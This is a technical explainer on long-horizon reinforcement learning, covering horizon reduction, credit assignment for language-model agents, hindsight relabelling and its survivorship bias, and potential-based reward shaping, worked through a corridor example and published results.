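Park and colleagues tested whether more data could make up for a long horizon. They generated up to a billion steps for each of four simulated tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were steering a humanoid through a giant maze, rearranging eight cubes, and solving two button puzzles with a robot arm. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and none ever succeeded at rearranging the cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem.

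They then shortened the horizon in different ways. One variant only replaced one-step updates with updates of 25 or 50 steps. Another used no value function and imitated the data with a high-level and a low-level policy. Their own method, SHARSA, combines the two ideas. A high-level policy trained by imitation proposes 32 subgoals, an n-step value function picks the best of them, and a low-level policy imitates the data to get there. These are the success rates in per cent with a billion steps of data, after one million of the five million gradient steps:

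| Task | One-step updates | n-step updates | Two-level imitation | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 5 | 82 | 19 | 48 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 20 | 4 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 11 | 7 | 2 | 56 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the maze, longer updates alone accounted for most of the improvement, and the advantage lasted. At the end of training on 100 million steps of data, the success rate was 36 per cent with one-step updates and 91 per cent with n-step updates. With the cubes, only the methods with two policies made any progress. Park and colleagues attribute this to a separate difficulty, that the best next action for a distant goal can depend on the whole layout of the task. A single policy may be unable to represent that relationship even when the values are correct. It is easier to train one policy to choose the next subgoal and another to reach it.

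No method mastered all four tasks. Like n-step returns, SHARSA also assumes that the recorded moves are close to optimal over short stretches. When the agent predicts future states with a learned model instead of taking them from recordings, longer stretches reduce the bias from bootstrapping but let the model's errors accumulate, as Park, Park and colleagues point out in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*. Their model therefore predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once.

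Long jumps also discard information. With jumps of up to three steps in the corridor, cells 6, 7 and 8 are all one jump from the goal and have the same value, so an agent in cell 7 cannot use the values to choose between moving left and right. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by using the jumps only to choose subgoals, but the order of the values still got worse when n was too large. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to determine the best policy from the data.

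An n-step update divides the number of sequential updates by a constant, which the designer has to tune for each task. Halving the path repeatedly reduces that number much further. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* repeatedly splits a recorded stretch at its midpoint until it reaches single steps, then trains on the shortest pieces first. A 500-step stretch needs nine levels, and a 4,000-step stretch needs twelve. *Transitive RL* also combines two shorter trips into a longer one, but picks the waypoint at random from the states between start and goal on the same recorded run. A learner that may pick any state as a waypoint tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. Earlier methods with this problem never succeeded on most of the robot tasks in that paper.

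Halving a trip clearly spreads value faster, but its effect on accuracy is less obvious. The estimate for a long trip includes the errors of both halves. If every combination adds an error ε in the same direction, the estimate for a 512-step trip is off by 511ε, the same as with one-step updates. *Transitive RL* still outperformed earlier methods on very long robot tasks, so errors in practice may not add up this simply.

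### One score for a whole run

Language models that act as agents, for example by shopping on a website, often get a single score at the end of the task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on such agents in *The Horizon Gap* and found that a final score becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers therefore construct scores for individual steps. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that the step scores used in training and evaluation may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress, so both could be wrong in the same way.

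*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* isolates the effect of length by using tasks that require the same decision rules and reasoning and differ only in how many actions they take. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, which the paper attributes to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment.

A common training method for these agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives a score R_i. The method subtracts the group's mean score μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

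A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

Training then makes every action in attempt i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative, with the same weight for every action. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and success scores 1 and failure 0. Each action in a successful attempt gets a weight of 1.73, and each action in a failed one gets −0.58. In the corridor, the drop in a successful 14-step trip would get the same 1.73 as the thirteen useful moves. If an agent wasted time in cell 0 and then walked to cell 8 just as time ran out, every step of that walk would get −0.58.

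GRPO uses full returns, so it accumulates no bootstrapping errors. Its credit can also be correct on average. Attempts that include the drop fail more often than attempts that move right in cell 6, so over many attempts the drop gets less credit. But each attempt's score also depends on all its other actions, and the more actions there are, the more attempts it takes to detect the effect of one.

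### Judging actions by the outcome

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, try to divide the credit more precisely. Their method, HCAPO, builds on an idea that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2019, which is to compare how likely an action is with and without knowledge of the outcome:

ρ = h(a | s, outcome)/π(a | s)

Here π is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and h is the probability that it chose a, given how the run ended. When the run succeeds, Bayes' rule implies that ρ equals the probability of success after a divided by the probability of success from s. Suppose an agent in cell 6 picks each of its three actions with equal probability. It then succeeds within the time limit with probability 0.8 after going right, 0.4 after going left and 0.3 after the drop. Its overall probability of success is 0.5,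 so ρ is 1.6 for right, 0.8 for left and 0.6 for the drop. Multiplying the credit by ρ favours the actions that made success more likely.

Neither probability is easy to calculate for a language model, because its possible actions include any text it could write. Tan and colleagues therefore add the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to each action it took, averaged over the words or word fragments in that action. They divide this number by its average over all actions in the run and limit the result to a fixed range. This method only requires the model to score existing text, and the scoring took about 8 per cent of the training time.

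The true ratio ρ compares the same action with and without knowledge of the outcome, while HCAPO's substitute compares different actions from different states. If a web page has only one button, pressing it has a probability of 1 in either case, so its true ratio is 1. HCAPO may give it a much higher score because it was easy to predict.

HCAPO adds the resulting credit to the ordinary GRPO score. In successful runs, it sets negative corrections to zero, so a useless action keeps its GRPO credit but gets nothing extra. HCAPO helps little with failed runs, because if failure scores 0, multiplying by ρ still gives 0, and useful moves remain indistinguishable from mistakes.

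Tan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, its success rate was 77.6 per cent with GRPO and 91.4 per cent with HCAPO. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the rates were 66.1 and 73.8 per cent. GiGPO, an earlier method that refines credit using states shared between attempts, reached 90.8 per cent on ALFWorld and 72.8 per cent on WebShop. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the results support finer credit assignment in general more than HCAPO in particular.

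The same comparison includes PPO, which trains a second network to estimate values. On ALFWorld, PPO scored 80.4 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly better than GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did much worse, scoring 54.4 per cent against GRPO's 72.8 per cent. A learned value function can thus help or hurt, depending on how well the network learns it.

HCAPO also shortened the agents' runs on WebShop from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. These runs are short compared with the thousands of steps in the robot mazes, although each WebShop step can involve a lot of text. The method relies on the model to evaluate its own actions, which Tan and colleagues expect to work less well in small models.

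## Hindsight relabelling: learning from the goals that were reached

Suppose the corridor agent starts at cell 0 with cell 9 as its goal, walks 0-1-2-1-2-3 and runs out of time. Each of its five moves earns −1, so the rewards don't show which moves were good. Hindsight relabelling stores the walk a second time with cell 3 as the goal. Because the walk reached cell 3, the learner has a successful example before the agent has ever reached cell 9.

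Andrychowicz and colleagues call their version hindsight experience replay (HER). They compare it to learning hockey, where a player whose shot misses the net to the right can conclude that it would have scored if the net had been further right.

### The algorithm

HER is an addition to an existing learning algorithm. The designer supplies that algorithm, a reward function r(s, a, g) that works for any goal g, and a rule for choosing extra goals. Training then repeats this loop:

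1. Pick a goal g and a starting state.
2. Run the current policy with g as an input, adding some noise to its actions so that it explores.
3. When the episode is over, go through its steps. For each one, compute the reward for g and store the step together with g.
4. Pick one or more extra goals that the agent reached during the episode. The simplest rule takes the goal it reached at the end.
5. For each extra goal g′, compute the reward of the step again and store another copy, with g′ in place of g.
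6. Draw random batches from the stored steps, original and relabelled alike, and update the networks.

Steps 4 and 5 are new. They are valid because the goal does not affect how the environment responds to an action, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes. Kaelbling's all-goals updating relied on the same fact, but it updated every goal after every step, which is impractical when there are too many goals to list. HER instead picks a few goals that the agent is known to have reached.

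HER needs off-policy learning because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses. The agent walked to cell 3 while trying to reach cell 9, so the walk does not show what its policy would do if cell 3 were the goal. A method that evaluates a policy by averaging the returns of its own runs would get the wrong value for cell 3 if it used this walk. Q-learning avoids this because its update uses the value of the best next action for the new goal, whichever action the agent took.

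The program must be able to compute the reward for any goal, because nobody observed the reward for cell 3 during the walk. A success test f_g(s) makes this easy. If a person instead pressed a button when the robot reached g, the program could not work out the reward for a different goal g′. The program also needs a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. In the corridor that goal is the cell itself, and in the robot tasks it is the object's current position.

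### Joining the pieces of a failed walk

The relabelled walk takes five steps to reach cell 3, but cell 3 is only three steps from cell 0. Bootstrapping recovers the shorter distance from the same five steps. The table shows the Q-values for a goal at cell 3, with no discounting, a learning rate of 1 and starting values of 0. Each sweep updates every recorded action once, using the values from the previous sweep.

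| Action | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Returns in the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in cell 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Right in cell 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4, −2 |
| Left in cell 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Right in cell 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent visited cell 2 twice, going left the first time and right the second. The update for cell 1 uses the better of these two actions, so it joins the beginning of the walk to its last step and skips the detour. After three sweeps, all four values are correct and no longer change.

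This calculation ignores actions the agent never took, such as moving left in cell 1. Under the step penalty, moving left would look better than moving right until the agent tried it, because its value starts at 0.

The detour is useful too. If the program relabels the step from cell 2 back to cell 1 with cell 1 as the goal, that step becomes an example of the best action.

In a table, relabelling with other goals doesn't change the values for cell 9, because each goal has separate entries. Relabelling can help with a goal the agent has never reached only if a network generalises from one goal to another. After many examples in which moving right leads to a higher-numbered goal, a network may predict that moving right also leads to cell 9.

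### Bits and robot arms

In the bit-flipping task, a DQN could solve strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. A 50-bit string has about 10¹⁵ possible states, so the agent can have visited only a tiny fraction of them, and the network had to generalise. This task makes generalising easy because the best policy for every goal is to flip any bit that differs from the target. The network can learn part of that rule from a relabelled run, whichever state the run ends in.

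Andrychowicz and colleagues ran their main experiments on a simulated robot arm with seven joints and three tasks: pushing a box across a table, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. They used DDPG, the algorithm for continuous actions from the previous section, with γ = 0.98. At that discount factor every correct value lies between −50 and 0, so they clipped the training targets to this range.

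DDPG with relabelling solved all three tasks almost perfectly. Success meant ending within 7 centimetres of the target, or 20 for sliding. Without relabelling, DDPG solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for rarely visited states produced some progress only on sliding. Since these 2017 results, relabelling has become a standard component of goal-reaching agents.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the extra goals:

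- final: the goal reached at the end of the episode;
- future: k random states that came later in the same episode than the step in question;
- episode: k random states from anywhere in the same episode;
- random: k random states from the whole of training so far.

The future rule with k = 4 or 8 worked best, and it was the only one that solved the sliding task almost perfectly. A state from later in the same episode is a goal the step may have helped to reach, while a state from another episode may be unrelated to the step. Values of k above 8 made results worse. One stored copy in five keeps the original goal at k = 4, but only one in 17 would at k = 16, so the network would rarely train on the goals the designer cares about.

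"Hindsight Experience Replay" also tested relabelling with the same goal in every episode, and DDPG again did much better with relabelling than without it. Learning was faster still when training used many goals, so the paper recommends training on many even when only one matters.

The researchers then moved the lifting policy from the simulator to a physical robot, where a separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. The robot succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had always received exact positions in training and failed when the estimates were slightly off. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about a centimetre in the box's position, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Ten trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that a policy trained with only a success test can work on real hardware.

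### Goals far from anything the agent has reached

Suppose the corridor agent picks its actions at random and an episode lasts nine steps. It reaches cell 3 in about 52 per cent of episodes. It reaches cell 9 only if it goes right at every step. The chance of going right is 1/2 in eight of the cells and 1/3 in cell 6, where the drop is a third option, so the agent reaches cell 9 on average once in 2⁸ × 3 = 768 episodes. Relabelling therefore produces plenty of data about nearby goals and almost none about the distant one.

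Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the result as an implicit curriculum. As the agent gets better at reaching nearby goals, its runs end further away, and the relabelled goals move outwards too. This works only if there are goals of intermediate difficulty. They later found that episodes of the lifting task did not need to start with the box already in the gripper if some of the targets were on the table. The arm can push the box to those targets, whereas relabelling provides no goals in the air if the box never leaves the table.

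Lyu and Sato (2024) point out in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* that when the goal is very far from the start, the probability of reaching it by random exploration falls exponentially, and the agent then learns only from failures. They build on an earlier method, MEGA, which sends the agent to places it has reached but rarely visited, expanding the known region until it includes the real goals. MEGA also draws its relabelled goals from several sources, including goals that the agent pursued or reached in earlier episodes.

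For each recorded step from s to s′, Lyu and Sato's method adds an invented step from s′ back to s, calculates the action that would cause it, and relabels it with a state from earlier in the run as the goal. The agent can then also learn the way back from a walk away from the start. This improved performance and stability in several simulated mazes. The method requires that the agent can undo its moves, which was true in all of their mazes. In the corridor, reversing the drop would create a jump from cell 2 to cell 6 that no action can produce.

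Relabelling also does not speed up bootstrapping. It places a success at the end of a run, but the value still moves back one step per update, so a distance of 3 took three sweeps in the table above. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) describes this slow propagation as the remaining bottleneck.

### Bad luck disappears from the data

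So far, every action has had a fixed result. Now suppose cell 0 has a catapult. One time in four it throws the agent straight to cell 9, and otherwise it breaks the agent, which stays in cell 0 forever. With a goal reward and γ = 0.9, using the catapult is worth 0.25. Walking to cell 9 takes nine steps and is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the agent should walk.

Every relabelled copy of the throw has cell 9 as its goal if the catapult works and cell 0 if it fails, so the copies for cell 9 include only successful throws. A relabelled goal is always one that the agent reached, so the runs in which bad luck kept the agent from the goal are missing.

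The copies that keep the original goal still include those failures, which reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose the agent uses the catapult 100 times while aiming for cell 9, with k = 4. The 25 successes produce 125 copies for cell 9, counting originals, while the 75 failures produce only 75. The catapult then seems to work 62.5 per cent of the time, so the agent values it at 0.625 and prefers it to walking. With k = 8, it seems to work 75 per cent of the time.

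Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias and derive its exact size. Let g_π be the goal the agent was pursuing, g_r the goal in the stored copy, and T the number of steps left in the run. Among the stored copies of action a in state s that have the goal g_r, the next state s′ has the probability

f(s′ | s, a, g_r, g_π, T) = f(s′ | s, a) × f(g_r | s′, π(s′, g_π), g_π, T − 1) / f(g_r | s, a, g_π, T)

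The fraction, called the bias ratio, is the probability that the program stores g_r given s′, divided by the probability before s′ is known. For the catapult with k = 4, a copy has cell 9 as its goal with probability 1 after a success and 1/5 after a failure, which averages to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The ratio is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 for success and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for failure. Multiplying the true probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent by these ratios gives 62.5 and 37.5 per cent.

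If every action has a fixed result, s and a already determine s′, so finding out s′ adds no information and the ratio is 1. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that HER is unbiased in any deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. This may be why HER did so well on the simulated arms.

To show the effect in practice, Schramm and colleagues built a gridworld with two routes to the goal. The short one passes a square that has a 75 per cent chance of stopping the robot permanently, and the long one is safe. With ordinary Q-learning, the robot learned the correct values and took the safe route, but with relabelling it took the short route and reached the goal less often.

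Blier and Ollivier give a more extreme counterexample. They take any environment with finitely many states and add an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. In the corridor, this action would reach a given goal one time in ten. But wherever the agent lands, the relabelled copies treat that state as the goal, so the action appears to reach it in a single step. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this action from every state and for every goal. In their experiments, agents trained with HER learned to choose it every time.

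### Correcting for chance

An early remedy, ARCHER, gives relabelled and original copies different fixed weights in training. A later one, BHER, calculates a weight for each copy. Schramm and colleagues consider BHER's derivation wrong because it assumes the stored goal provides no information about the next state.

Their own method, USHER, cannot simply divide by the bias ratio. Relabelled copies for cell 9 contain no failed throws at all, and no weight can bring them back. USHER therefore chooses a fraction α of its replacement goals at random from all possible goals, regardless of what happened in the run. Leaving out the conditions that do not change, each copy then gets the weight

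W = f(g_r | s, a) / ( α f(g_r | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g_r | s′) )

In the catapult example with α = 0.1, if we leave out the original copies, successes make up 92.5 per cent of this mixture for cell 9 and failures 7.5 per cent. Multiplying these shares by their weights, 0.27 and 10 respectively, gives the true probabilities of 0.25 for success and 0.75 for failure.

In practice, a network has to estimate f, the chance that a given goal will be reached later in the run. This chance depends on the goal the agent was pursuing, so USHER's value function takes both that goal and the goal that determines the reward as inputs. Each training update needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as in HER.

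Large weights also make learning noisy, because a few rare copies can dominate an update. Schramm and colleagues limit the value function's weights to a range around 1, and got the best results with a range of about 0.77 to 1.3. This range would leave most of the bias in the catapult example, where the correct weights are 0.27 and 10. How tightly to limit the weights therefore depends on how random the task is.

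USHER did as well as HER on simulated arm tasks without randomness, and better where chance mattered:

- In a driving task with a traffic light, the car trained with HER ran the red light, while the car trained with USHER waited.
- A mobile robot had to throw a ball to a target, and in half of the episodes wind could blow the ball off course. It succeeded 75 per cent of the time with USHER and 55 per cent with HER.
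- A wheeled robot could take a short route that was sometimes blocked. With HER it kept driving into the obstacle, while with USHER it hit the obstacle once and then went around. In simulation the success rates were nearly 100 per cent and about 50 per cent. On the physical robot, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4, a difference that could easily be luck.

Blier and Ollivier remove the bias in a different way, by never choosing a goal according to what happened later. In the table version of their method, δ-DQN, each recorded step changes two entries. With η as the learning rate, the updates are

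q(s, a, g_s) ← q(s, a, g_s) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η ( γ max over a′ of q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g) )

Here g_s is the goal that state s satisfies, and g is a goal picked at random, independently of the run. The first update supplies the reward for a goal the agent has reached, so the agent never has to find a reward by luck. The second update spreads value between states as usual. Because g does not depend on the outcome, failures are counted at the rate they occur.

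However, the second update rarely involves a goal near the agent, so value spreads slowly. Blier and Ollivier tested their method on a continuous version of bit-flipping with random noise. When they added the freezing action, their method still learned but HER did not. HER was the most efficient method wherever it could learn, though, and only HER solved the task of pushing a box with a robot arm. Schramm and colleagues found Blier and Ollivier's method unstable, with estimates that grew without limit and then collapsed. For tasks with little randomness, plain HER is still the better choice.

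### Multi-step returns on relabelled runs

Multi-step returns would spread value faster, but they also include the effects of poor recorded moves, which are common in relabelled runs. This bias is separate from the bias due to chance and occurs even when nothing is random. In the walk 0-1-2-1-2-3 with cell 3 as the goal, the first move from cell 1 to cell 2 has a true value of −2. Its three-step target includes the detour back to cell 1, so it adds −3 for the three moves to −1 for the value of cell 2, giving −4.

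For tasks where the agent has to stay at the goal after arriving, Wu and Chen divide this bias into two parts. The shooting bias comes from steps on the way to the goal, like the detour, and the shifting bias comes from steps after the agent reaches it. Suppose the corridor agent could stand still and the program relabels the walk with cell 2 as the goal. The move from cell 1 to cell 2 should be worth −1, because the agent could then stay. But the recorded agent left cell 2 and came back, so the three-step target is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2. The shifting bias lowers the value of the goal itself, and bootstrapping passes this error to every state that leads to the goal.

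Some earlier remedies reduce the influence of the recorded actions. *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes combining targets of different lengths, or using a learned model of the environment to simulate what the current policy would have done. Wu and Chen found that both worked only for small numbers of steps. Weighting recorded actions by how likely the current policy is to choose them does not help much either. With a deterministic policy, the update reverts to one step whenever the recorded action differs from the policy's choice.

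Wu and Chen argue that the bias is sometimes useful. When the recorded actions are better than those of the current policy, the multi-step target is higher and closer to the best possible value. In the walk above, the agent moved from cell 1 to cell 2 twice. The second time it went straight on to cell 3, which gives the correct target of −2. Their method, BR-MHER, therefore learns from the upper end of the range of targets for each action, and cuts off returns to limit the shifting bias. It learned reliably with returns of up to ten steps, but they tested it only in deterministic environments. Where results are random, the highest targets may come from lucky runs, and preferring them would bring back the problem of the catapult.

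### Borrowing actions from other goals

Relabelling gives an action credit only for goals that the agent reached after taking it. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps HER and adds two terms to the policy's training objective to try to get more from each run. The first trains the policy to imitate the recorded action when the goal is relabelled. The second applies to the original goal and pulls the policy towards a mixture of the actions that a slightly older copy of the policy would choose for the goals visited in the run.

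In the corridor, an agent that has reached cell 3 but never cell 9 has no successful action to imitate for cell 9. It can get from cell 2 to cell 3, and the second term makes it more likely to try the same move when the goal is cell 9. But the run also visited cells 0 and 1, so the mixture includes moves to the left. The term makes the agent try actions known to reach some cell, and the Q-function still has to determine which of them lead to the goal.

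Lei and colleagues report these success rates in per cent, on simulated tasks like those of 2017 and one with a robot hand:

| Task | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, reaching | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Arm, pushing | 10.2 | 9.4 | 60.5 |
| Arm, lifting | 15.3 | 10.8 | 35.4 |
| Hand, reaching | 23.4 | 17.6 | 75.5 |

GCHR builds on SAC, another algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG with relabelling solved pushing almost perfectly in 2017, so the low figures probably reflect short training, and the comparison is mainly about learning speed. Most of the gain came from the mixture of actions rather than imitation. Adding noise to the actions in the pushing task did the most harm to methods based only on imitating relabelled runs. These methods treat every action that preceded a success as a good one, as HER mistakenly does with the catapult.

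### Goals stated in words

A robot that follows written instructions has no simple formula that turns a state into a goal. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They use a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, to work out what a failed attempt achieved. In one example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead. The method relabels the attempt as a success for the instruction "put the tape in the bowl".

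The method builds on GRPO, which compares the scores of several attempts at the same task and learns nothing when all of them fail. A vision-language model takes one failed attempt as input and generates an instruction that fits it, or reports that nothing meaningful happened. It then scores every attempt in the group against that same instruction, so that GRPO can compare the scores, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 when the outcome is unclear.

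GRPO is an on-policy method, so it needs a correction to learn from attempts that the robot made under a different instruction. The exact correction, from *Hindsight policy gradients*, multiplies together the ratios of action probabilities from all the steps so far. Over these long runs, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², so most of the data would have almost no weight. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94. This is slightly biased but stable, while the exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

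In simulation, the method matched the final performance of GRPO with about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical arm that at first never succeeded at the green-container task, it reached a success rate of 56 per cent after 160 attempts, against 22 per cent for GRPO. The relabelled instructions had to fit the behaviour. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, shuffling only the instructions between groups cut success from 94 per cent to zero. The method helps less when the robot keeps failing in the same way, because there are few different achievements to name.

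Researchers have also applied relabelling to language models. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) deals with instructions that impose several conditions. If a response meets only some of them, the method rewrites the instruction to contain just those, so the response counts as a success. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels a wrong calculation as the solution to a modified problem whose answer is the result it reached. This is riskier than relabelling a walk in the corridor, where every recorded move is possible, because a written line of arithmetic can be false, and a calculation that contains 7 × 8 = 54 is not a valid solution to any problem.

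*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) focuses on errors of this kind. It relabels failed runs of agents that browse websites and call software tools. For example, an agent may compare seven suppliers and choose one slightly above the price limit. The agent has failed the task, but its comparison is sound. One language model writes a new request that the run does satisfy, and a second, independently trained model must confirm the match. This check and a filter for runs with serious reasoning errors together reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent.

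Ding then fine-tuned several models on the relabelled runs together with the successful ones. These models scored 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points higher than models trained on successes alone, and 12 to 18 points higher than models trained on the same failures without new labels. Relabelling 3,000 runs cost about three dollars. The two judges check that a run satisfies the new request, but not that the same actions would usually do so, so the training data can still include runs that succeeded by luck.

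*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) describes ECHO, a system that changes the steps as well as the goal. After each run, ECHO asks the language model which other goals it could have reached and how. It saves the answers as short written plans to use later, without changing the model's parameters. Given the walk 0-1-2-1-2-3, it could write down the route 0-1-2-3 at once, whereas Q-learning needs several rounds of updates to find it. If ECHO already has a plan for a goal, it keeps the shorter one. So if a plan is short because it leaves out a necessary step, ECHO would never replace it with a longer, correct one, although Hu and colleagues say that this rarely happened.

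ECHO's paper tests the method in a text-based gridworld where an agent has to find objects in four rooms. ECHO's average reward was 80 per cent higher than that of a standard agent without memory. Of 40 rewritten plans checked, 34 led the agent to the goal, and only two of the six failures came from impossible steps. On a second task, answering questions by contacting simulated colleagues, ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question, but a simpler method that writes general notes on its mistakes was slightly more accurate. Ding also turned ECHO's rewritten runs into training data and got worse results than with relabelling alone. AgentHER's paper attributes this to the rewriting, which can amplify errors in reasoning.

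## Adding distance to the reward without changing the best policy

Hindsight relabelling deals with a distant goal by changing the goal while keeping the same reward function. Another remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer to the original goal. The crudest version replaces the success test with a penalty after every step equal to the agent's straight-line distance to the goal.

This fails when a wall blocks the straight line to the goal. Suppose we bend the corridor into a U, with cells 0 to 4 on one side of a wall and cells 5 to 9 on the other, so that cell 9 is directly behind cell 0. The straight-line distance from cell 0 to the goal is now 1, but the walk takes nine steps, and the distance rises to 4.1 at cell 4 before it falls. With γ = 0.9, the penalties on that walk add up to 14.9. An agent that presses left in cell 0 forever gets a penalty of 1 per step, which adds up to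 10, so the best policy under this reward is to stay in cell 0. At γ = 0.99 walking is better, with a total penalty of 20.2 against 100. Even then, the penalty grows on each of the first four steps, so an agent that only tries small changes to what it already does has little reason to continue.

### Progress without a charge for retreat

Rewarding progress instead of closeness can make the agent loop. Suppose the straight corridor keeps its step penalty and the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. Each step to the right then earns 3 − 1 = 2. Walking from cell 2 to cell 6 and taking the drop back to cell 2 earns 4 × 2 − 1 = 7, so without discounting the best policy is to repeat this loop forever.

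Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

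Designers now sometimes ask language models to write such rewards, which carries the same risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A bonus given once per milestone cannot accumulate this way, but it can still change which run the agent prefers.

In the corridor, the agent no longer gains from looping if moving left subtracts as much reward as moving right adds. Each step left then subtracts 3, and the drop, which goes back four cells, subtracts 12. Including step penalties, a lap gains 8 on the way right and loses 13 at the drop. The total is −5, exactly the penalty for five steps.

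### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general rule in 1999. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for better states. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

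The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence this term, because it depends only on the starting state. If a run never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Without discounting, a run that never ends has a return of minus infinity under the step penalty, with or without shaping.

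Since the sum is the same for every run from a given start, it is also the same on average when moves are random. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s):

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the best, and a policy that was two points worse is still two points worse. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal.

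Leaving γ out of the formula can change the best policy. The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals F plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so it gives the agent a small extra reward for being in states with a high potential.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. Other changes may still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all those that preserve a given task's best policies. The potential may also change during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potentials while the agent learns. Potentials that depend on the action need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that one method for converting any reward into such a potential can alter the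 best policy.

### The potential where an episode ends

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can change the best policy. In its example, an agent chooses between two exits with rewards of 0 and 100. If the first exit has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped rewards include 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent then prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

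Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. That does not help, because the states just before the two exits can have potentials that differ in the same way. Setting the potential of the exits to zero works, because the shaping reward on the last step then cancels what the agent has accumulated from shaping on the way.

The rule also applies to step limits if the learning algorithm treats them as real endings. The same state may then have a potential of zero in a run that stops there and its ordinary potential in a run that passes through it. If the algorithm instead bootstraps from the state where the run stopped, it still counts the reward expected after that state, so the state should keep its ordinary potential.

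If the potential is zero at every ending and negative elsewhere, shaping rewards any step that ends the episode, even a fatal one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyzes this effect in a grid where falling into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the largest possible distance. Halfway to the goal, a good step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps from -0.5 to zero. Over a whole episode, reaching the goal and dying in the lava yield the same discounted shaping total, so only the task's own reward separates them. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent's early experience makes the lava look attractive.

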